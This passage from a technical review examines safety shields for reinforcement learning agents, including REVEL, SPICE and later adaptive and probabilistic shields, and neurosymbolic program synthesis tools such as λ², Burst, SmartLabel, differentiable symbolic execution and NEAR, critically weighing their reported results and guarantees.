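Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by 89 percent compared with CPO and by 73 percent compared with CSC-MBPO. These figures are based on geometric means of the per-task ratios. Measured by total violations, the reductions are 66 and 44 percent. The geometric mean gives great weight to two tasks, the mountain car and the obstacle to the side, where SPICE nearly eliminated violations. On the other six tasks, it shows a reduction of 64 percent against CPO but only 8 percent against CSC-MBPO,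 and SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on three of them. The evidence that SPICE is safer than CPO is strong, but its advantage over CSC-MBPO, which uses a neural predictor of danger, seems to depend on the task. SPICE's policies performed about as well as CSC-MBPO's and, in most cases, nearly as well as CPO's.

SPICE's violations had several causes. A linear approximation can be wrong, and a five-step plan can miss a danger further ahead. Looking further ahead did not always help, because model errors accumulate with each predicted step. With a long horizon, SPICE sometimes found no plan it could show to be safe, so it switched to a simple backup controller with no safety guarantee.

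The violation counts in the REVEL and SPICE papers are not comparable. On the mountain car, for instance, CPO averaged 3.6 violations in the REVEL paper and had 2,374 in the SPICE paper.

### When the model or the safety rule is wrong

REVEL's guarantee covers the worst case, but only if the hand-written model includes everything the environment can do. SPICE doesn't need a hand-written model, but its guarantee is statistical, and its first policy runs without a shield because there is no model yet.

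A shield can fail if its model of the train leaves out wet rails. If wet rails halve the braking power, the train needs 400 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, and a shield that allows for 200 will let it run past the end of the track. The safety rule can also be incomplete. An agent that always obeys the speed limit may still hit a pedestrian. Anderson and colleagues warned about both problems in the REVEL paper, noting that correct safety specifications are hard to write and that inexpert users "may feel an unwarranted sense of security."

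This is a serious objection to calling a verified agent safe without saying what the proof covers, but a weaker argument for training without a shield. A reward function can also be wrong, and DDPG and CPO broke rules that the researchers had stated correctly. Engineers can at least check an explicit model against measurements.

Later work treats the same weakness as a practical problem. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that a shielded agent may break its specification if the model's structure differs from the real environment's. A wrong assumption can also make a shield block useful actions, so the agent never finishes its task. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that detects violated assumptions during operation, repairs the specification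 and builds a new shield from it. This can keep an agent working when its surroundings change, but it cannot add a safety requirement that was left out of the specification.

### Shielding in 2025 and 2026

The REVEL paper lists its fixed environment model as a limitation and suggests updating the model during learning. Feng and colleagues developed a way to do this without giving up proofs. In one of their examples, a train runs on track whose slope is unknown. The shield first assumes the steepest possible descent and brakes early. As the train measures its actual acceleration, statistical inference tightens the bounds on the slope, and the shield lets the train brake later. An expert proves in advance that the shield is safe whenever the bounds are correct, and the system limits the total probability that any bound is wrong.

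In four case studies, the shielded agents never crashed, while unshielded agents crashed between about 90 and 990 times during training. Adapting the shield also improved performance. On one set of tracks, agents earned an average reward of 9.1 with an adaptive shield, compared with 5.8 with a fixed shield and 10.0 with no shield. Shielding took less than 15 percent of training time because the proofs were already done. However, someone with expertise has to write the model and prove that the shield works. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, 27 required little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

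Feng and colleagues also point out that most methods that, like SPICE, check safety during operation look only a limited number of steps ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address this by training a network to estimate the chance that a multi-step maneuver will end safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with similar task performance. The method doesn't need a complete model of the environment, but its safety estimates depend on the network's accuracy. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) make this dependence explicit by bounding expected safety costs in terms of a learned predictor's accuracy.

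Other researchers keep an explicit model and account for its uncertainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that keeps the agent safe across a set of possible transition probabilities estimated from samples. The shield provably permits exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the model, the shield and the policy in one loop, much as SPICE does. However, it assumes a finite set of states and prior knowledge of which transitions are possible, while SPICE works with continuous states and learns the transitions from data.

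The choice of replacement action also matters, because some safe actions are much better for the task than others. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticize shields that fall back on a fixed controller or a random safe action for this reason. Their shield simulates several safe actions and favors the one with the best predicted result. REVEL addresses the same problem by training its shield to imitate the improved policy, and SPICE does so by choosing a safe action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed.

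Building the model remains a barrier to wider use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers software that generates a model from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or read it. It can do this because the simulator's code already defines every transition. A real road or factory has no such code, and in 2025 Chaudhuri said neurosymbolic methods were not yet practical for some tasks, including learning programmatic policies for real-world robots.

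## Learning programs that contain neural networks

REVEL's shields are short programs built from linear formulas, but most useful code also needs lists, trees and functions that call themselves. Two of Dillig and Chaudhuri's joint papers show how to search for such code when no neural network is involved.

### Searching for ordinary code

Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2015), in *Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples*, presented λ², a tool that takes a few examples and returns a program that fits them. In one test, a teacher has a list of scores for each student and wants to drop each student's lowest score. One of the four examples is

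[[1, 3, 5], [5, 3, 2]] → [[3, 5], [5, 3]].

λ² starts from outlines with holes in them, such as "apply some unknown function *f* to every element of the list". It tests each outline before trying to fill the holes. The teacher's examples turn lists into lists, so λ² skips every outline that returns a number. It also uses known facts about list operations. For instance, the example [1, 1] → [2, 3] would rule out applying *f* to every element, because *f* cannot turn 1 into both 2 and 3.

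If λ² does not reject an outline, it works out examples for the hole. In this case, *f* must turn [1, 3, 5] into [3, 5] and [5, 3, 2] into [5, 3]. Since *f* shortens its list, it could be a filter, which keeps some numbers and deletes the rest. The filter cannot use a fixed cut-off, because 1 is deleted from [1, 3, 5] but kept in another example, where [3, 4, 1, 0] becomes [3, 4, 1]. After 115 seconds, λ² found a filter that keeps a number if some other number in the same list is lower.

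λ² tries the cheapest outlines first, with lower costs for simpler code, and its pruning never removes a program that fits the examples. The program it returns is therefore the simplest one that fits, which makes it unlikely to be a mere list of memorized cases. λ² solved all of the more than 40 test tasks, with a median time of 0.43 seconds. When Feser and colleagues switched off the type checks, over 60 percent of the tasks exceeded the ten-minute limit. Most tasks needed five examples or fewer, but one of the authors had chosen those examples.

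The simplest program may not be the intended one. The teacher's program deletes every score that ties for lowest, so [2, 2, 5] becomes [5]. None of the four examples contains a tie, so they cannot show whether the teacher wants this.

λ² works downwards from an outline. A bottom-up search instead builds small complete expressions, runs them on the example inputs and combines the results. Recursion is a problem for this approach, because the search cannot run a call to a function that it has not finished writing. Miltner, Trejo Nuñez and colleagues (2022), in *Bottom-Up Synthesis of Recursive Functional Programs using Angelic Execution*, solved this with a tool called Burst. *Angelic execution* assumes that the unfinished call returns whatever value would help, as long as the specification allows it.

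Their example is a function that lists the values down the right edge of a tree. For a tree with 1 at the top and 0 below it on the right, the answer is [1, 0]. Burst's first candidate calls itself on the right subtree and returns the result unchanged. This passes if the call is assumed to return [1, 0], but running the candidate gives an empty list. Burst then makes the assumption a requirement, finds no program that meets it, and forbids the assumption. The next candidate assumes that the call on the right subtree returns [0]. That candidate is also wrong, but its assumption is correct, and after Burst adds it to the specification, the search finds a program that works.

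Burst solved 43 of 45 tasks when the specification was a set of examples and 41 when it was a logical formula. Miltner and colleagues found that it solved more tasks than earlier tools with every type of specification they tried.

### When part of the program can be wrong

λ² and Burst discard any candidate that fails an example. This is safe because addition and list operations always give the right result. A neural network does not, and one mistake can make a synthesizer throw away the correct program.

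*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Dillig co-authored without Chaudhuri, shows how this happens in image editing, one of the applications in Dillig's 2025 keynotes. Suppose a user has a large photo collection and wants a separate crop of each person holding a baseball bat. The correct program finds each person next to a bat and crops the photo to that person. The synthesizer shows the user a photo of three players with bats, and the user supplies three crops. But the object detector misses the middle player's bat, so the correct program does not produce those three crops, and the synthesizer rejects it.

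In the paper's image-editing tests, 53 percent of the photos contained at least one of these errors, such as a missed object or a wrongly classified face.

### How SmartLabel works

SmartLabel, the tool that Barnaby and colleagues built, replaces each network's single answer with a set of plausible answers. It gets these sets from *conformal prediction*. For an image *x* and a possible label *y*, a score *s*(*x*, *y*) measures how badly the label fits the network's output. The prediction set contains every label whose score is low enough:

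*C*(*x*) = { *y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ τ }.

Images with known labels determine the threshold τ. It has to be high enough that

P(true label is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the error rate that the user will accept. This works for poor networks as well as good ones, though a poor network tends to need larger sets. It does assume that new images come from the same source as the ones used to set τ.

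In the paper's main example, a user wants to count the transactions above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. One list has four digits, with prediction sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The user reads the second digit as 0 and gives the answer 2. SmartLabel runs each candidate program on every combination of labels and keeps the program if 2 is among the possible outputs. Four candidates pass this test:

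| Program | Digits it counts | Possible outputs | If the second digit is 0 | If the second digit is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Above 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| P₂ | 7 and 8 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P₃ | Below 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| P₄ | 3 to 7 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

P₁ is the intended program. An ordinary synthesizer would have rejected it if the network had read the second digit as 8. Prediction sets prevent this, but they also keep more wrong programs, so SmartLabel has to ask the user for the label of one image or the correct output on a new input.

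SmartLabel chooses the question whose least helpful answer removes the most programs. If |*P*| is the number of candidates and |*P*ₐ| is the number left after answer *a*, the value of a question is

(|*P*| − maxₐ |*P*ₐ|) / |*P*|.

Suppose SmartLabel asks about the second digit. The answer 0 removes P₂, because P₂ could then only output 1. The answer 8 removes P₁ and P₃. At most three of the four programs remain, so the question's worst-case value is (4 − 3)/4, or one quarter. Asking about the third digit has a worst-case value of zero, because although the answer 6 would remove P₄, the answer 9 would leave all four programs in place.

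The user answers 0, and P₁, P₃ and P₄ remain. A different list, such as a clearly written 7, 8 and 9, can separate them because they would output 3, 0 and 1 respectively. SmartLabel continues until no further answer could distinguish the remaining programs on any input in the user's collection, and then returns one of them.

Running a program on every combination of labels quickly becomes slow, since just five images with four possible labels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. SmartLabel reduces the number by reasoning backwards from outputs the user has supplied. Suppose a program computes *a* + *b* × *c*, the user's answer is 16, and the prediction sets are {6, 7, 8} for *a*, {1, 2} for *b* and {2, 4} for *c*. The largest possible result is 8 + 2 × 4 = 16, so only one of the 12 combinations can be right. SmartLabel finds such limits with abstract interpretation, running intervals through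 the program in both directions. Without this step, SmartLabel took about twice as long to produce each question.

### SmartLabel's results and guarantee

Barnaby and colleagues tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic with photographed digits, running each task five times. On average, a task began with about 1,500 candidate programs. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98 percent of runs, after an average of 4.9 questions, with 5.5 seconds of computation per question. SampleSy and LearnSy, two earlier methods that treat every network output as correct, succeeded in 65 and 58 percent of runs.

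SampleSy chooses questions by a rule similar to SmartLabel's but doesn't use prediction sets, so the comparison is good evidence that prediction sets help. In the digit tasks, SampleSy found the right program in only 57 percent of runs, even though just 13 percent of the inputs contained a misread digit. SmartLabel found it in every run.

The number of rounds also depended on how questions were chosen. Random questions took an average of 94 rounds. Choosing the question with the best expected result, based on the networks' confidence, took 7.9 rounds, more than planning for the least helpful answer. Barnaby and colleagues explain that this is because networks are sometimes confident and wrong.

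SmartLabel failed in nine of the 560 runs. Two runs timed out. In the other seven, the intended program's set of possible outputs did not contain the true answer, because the right label was missing from a prediction set. A stricter confidence level fixed all seven but made the user wait longer.

These failures show the limits of the guarantee. Barnaby and colleagues prove that SmartLabel returns a program equivalent to the intended one if the intended program is among the initial candidates, every prediction set contains the true label, and the user answers correctly. For the first condition, the team listed every program up to a fixed size, which would be impractical in a general-purpose language. They suggest that a language model could propose the candidates instead, but it might not propose the intended program. Conformal prediction makes the second condition likely for any one image,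 but a collection can contain hundreds, and the condition must hold for all of them. The experiments did not test the third condition, because a script supplied perfect answers. A real user might misread a digit or overlook a bat.

"Equivalent" here means only that the two programs agree on every image in the collection if the networks' labels are correct. SmartLabel does not improve the detector, so the correct bat program will still skip players whose bats the detector misses. The 98 percent figure measures how often SmartLabel finds the right program, and the share of correctly edited photos could be much lower.

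### Training networks inside hand-written code

SmartLabel takes the networks as given and searches for the code. Chaudhuri has also worked on the reverse problem, in which people write the code and an algorithm trains the networks inside it. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, want the whole program to be safe on every allowed input. They illustrate the difficulty with a program of a few lines. Its input *x* lies between −5 and 5, and a network computes *y* from *x*. Then

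*z* = *x* + 10 if *y* ≤ 1, and *z* = *x* − 5 otherwise.

The program is safe if *z* never exceeds 1. The first branch gives values from 5 to 15, which are all unsafe, and the second gives values from −10 to 0, which are all safe, so the network must learn to always output more than 1. A small change in the weights usually leaves *z* unchanged, so gradient descent can't use *z* to train the network. DiffAI, a 2018 method for training networks against a verifier, fails on this program.

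Differentiable symbolic execution (DSE) assigns a probability to each branch a program can take. Suppose the program takes the unsafe branch when *y* is at most 1, and interval analysis bounds *y* between −2 and 2. Three quarters of that interval lies at or below 1, so DSE gives the unsafe branch a probability of 0.75. If training shifts the interval to [−1, 3], the probability falls to 0.5. The probability changes smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust them to reduce it.

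In a larger program, DSE samples paths τ through the code. If *U*(τ) measures how unsafe a path is and *p*(τ) is its probability, the gradient of the expected danger is

E[∇*U*(τ)] + E[*U*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ)].

Following the first term makes each path safer, while following the second makes dangerous paths less likely.

The samples can miss a rare unsafe path, so a low estimate of the danger does not prove that a program is safe. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore ran a separate, sound check after training. It divided the possible starting states into at least 10,000 boxes and measured the share of the resulting paths that it could prove safe. On 15 small tests, an extended version of DiffAI scored zero in 11, while DSE scored between 0.7 and 1 in all of them. In four control tasks, including a thermostat and an aircraft avoiding a collision, DSE reached about 0.8 with only 200 training examples.

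A score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the paths without a proof, so DSE often moves a program towards provable safety without reaching it. The racetrack task still shows why the safety signal is useful. Two cars had to avoid the walls and each other, but the training data came from a planner that ignored other cars, so the networks could not learn to avoid collisions from more of the same data. DSE could learn from the safety rule itself, and more of its paths were provably safe.

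In his research statement, Chaudhuri named network congestion controllers as a practical use for this work. A congestion controller decides how much data a computer may send before waiting for confirmation that earlier data has arrived. *Canopy* (2024) describes a way to train a neural controller with formal certificates. The controller adjusts a limit computed by TCP, the internet's standard transmission protocol. Canopy represents the controller's recent observations as intervals, runs them through the network and the TCP calculation, and checks that every possible result lies in an allowed range. Such a certificate covers the controller's decisions, but not how network traffic responds to them.

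### How readable the programs are

Chaudhuri calls neurosymbolic programs "potentially more interpretable" than neural networks. His main example is the NEAR program for "sniff" behavior in mice, which was nearly as accurate as a neural network. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) gives details that weaken the example.

NEAR, like λ², builds programs from outlines and explores the most promising first. Real data are noisy, so NEAR can rarely rule out an outline by logic. It instead fills the holes in each outline with neural networks, trains them, and uses the remaining error to estimate how well any completion could do. The estimate is optimistic because a large enough network can imitate almost any piece of code. If it never exceeds the true value by more than ε, the program that NEAR returns is within ε of the best one.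 The networks only guide the search and do not appear in the finished program.

The "sniff" program's 87 percent accuracy was better than NEAR's average on this task, which was 82 or 83 percent over three runs, depending on the search algorithm. Accuracy is also a poor measure for behavior that is rare in the data. An F1 score is high only if a classifier finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. A simple search that tried programs in order of size reached 85 percent accuracy but had an F1 score of only 0.22, compared with 0.48 for the neural network.

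F1 scores also show a trade-off between simplicity and performance. When Shah and colleagues heavily penalized complexity, NEAR produced a very short program that detected sniffing from the animals' positions in the cage and scored 0.22. A longer program scored 0.46, almost as good as the network, but the researchers concede that it is "more difficult to interpret".

Even the 87 percent program is harder to read than it looks. According to the published explanation, mice that are close together are sniffing. If a positive result means "sniff", a literal reading of the code supports this only up to a distance of about 8.5 units, and the result is negative between 8.5 and 12.8. However, NEAR's "if" computes both branches and takes a weighted average to keep the program differentiable, so the literal reading may also be wrong. A reader has to know how the DSL handles "if" before the code can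 explain the program's behavior.

These programs are still much easier to inspect than a network with thousands of weights. But Shah and colleagues did not test whether biologists understood them or made better decisions with them, and leave that to future work. Barnaby and colleagues point out that many users lack the expertise to check a synthesized program, which is one reason SmartLabel has users answer questions about images instead of showing them code.

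When a program contains neural networks, readable code shows only how the program uses their outputs. Anyone who knows the image-editing language can see that the bat program looks for people next to bats, but not which bats the detector will miss. The code still helps engineers locate faults. If a player is missing from the results, they can check whether the detector found the bat and whether the program then handled it correctly. If the detector missed the bat, explaining why requires other methods.

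### AI-written proofs for the symbolic part

Language models can help with proofs as well as code. Chaudhuri's 2025 chapter cites a method he developed with Thakur and others, in which a language model guides the search for a proof and software such as Lean checks the result. With this help, the symbolic parts of neurosymbolic programs could become much larger than REVEL's short shields and still come with proofs. Someone would still have to decide what to prove, and the proofs would not cover the networks. For example, an engineer could prove that the photo editor crops exactly those people who are next to a *detected* bat, and the proof would hold even for the photo in which the detector missed a bat.
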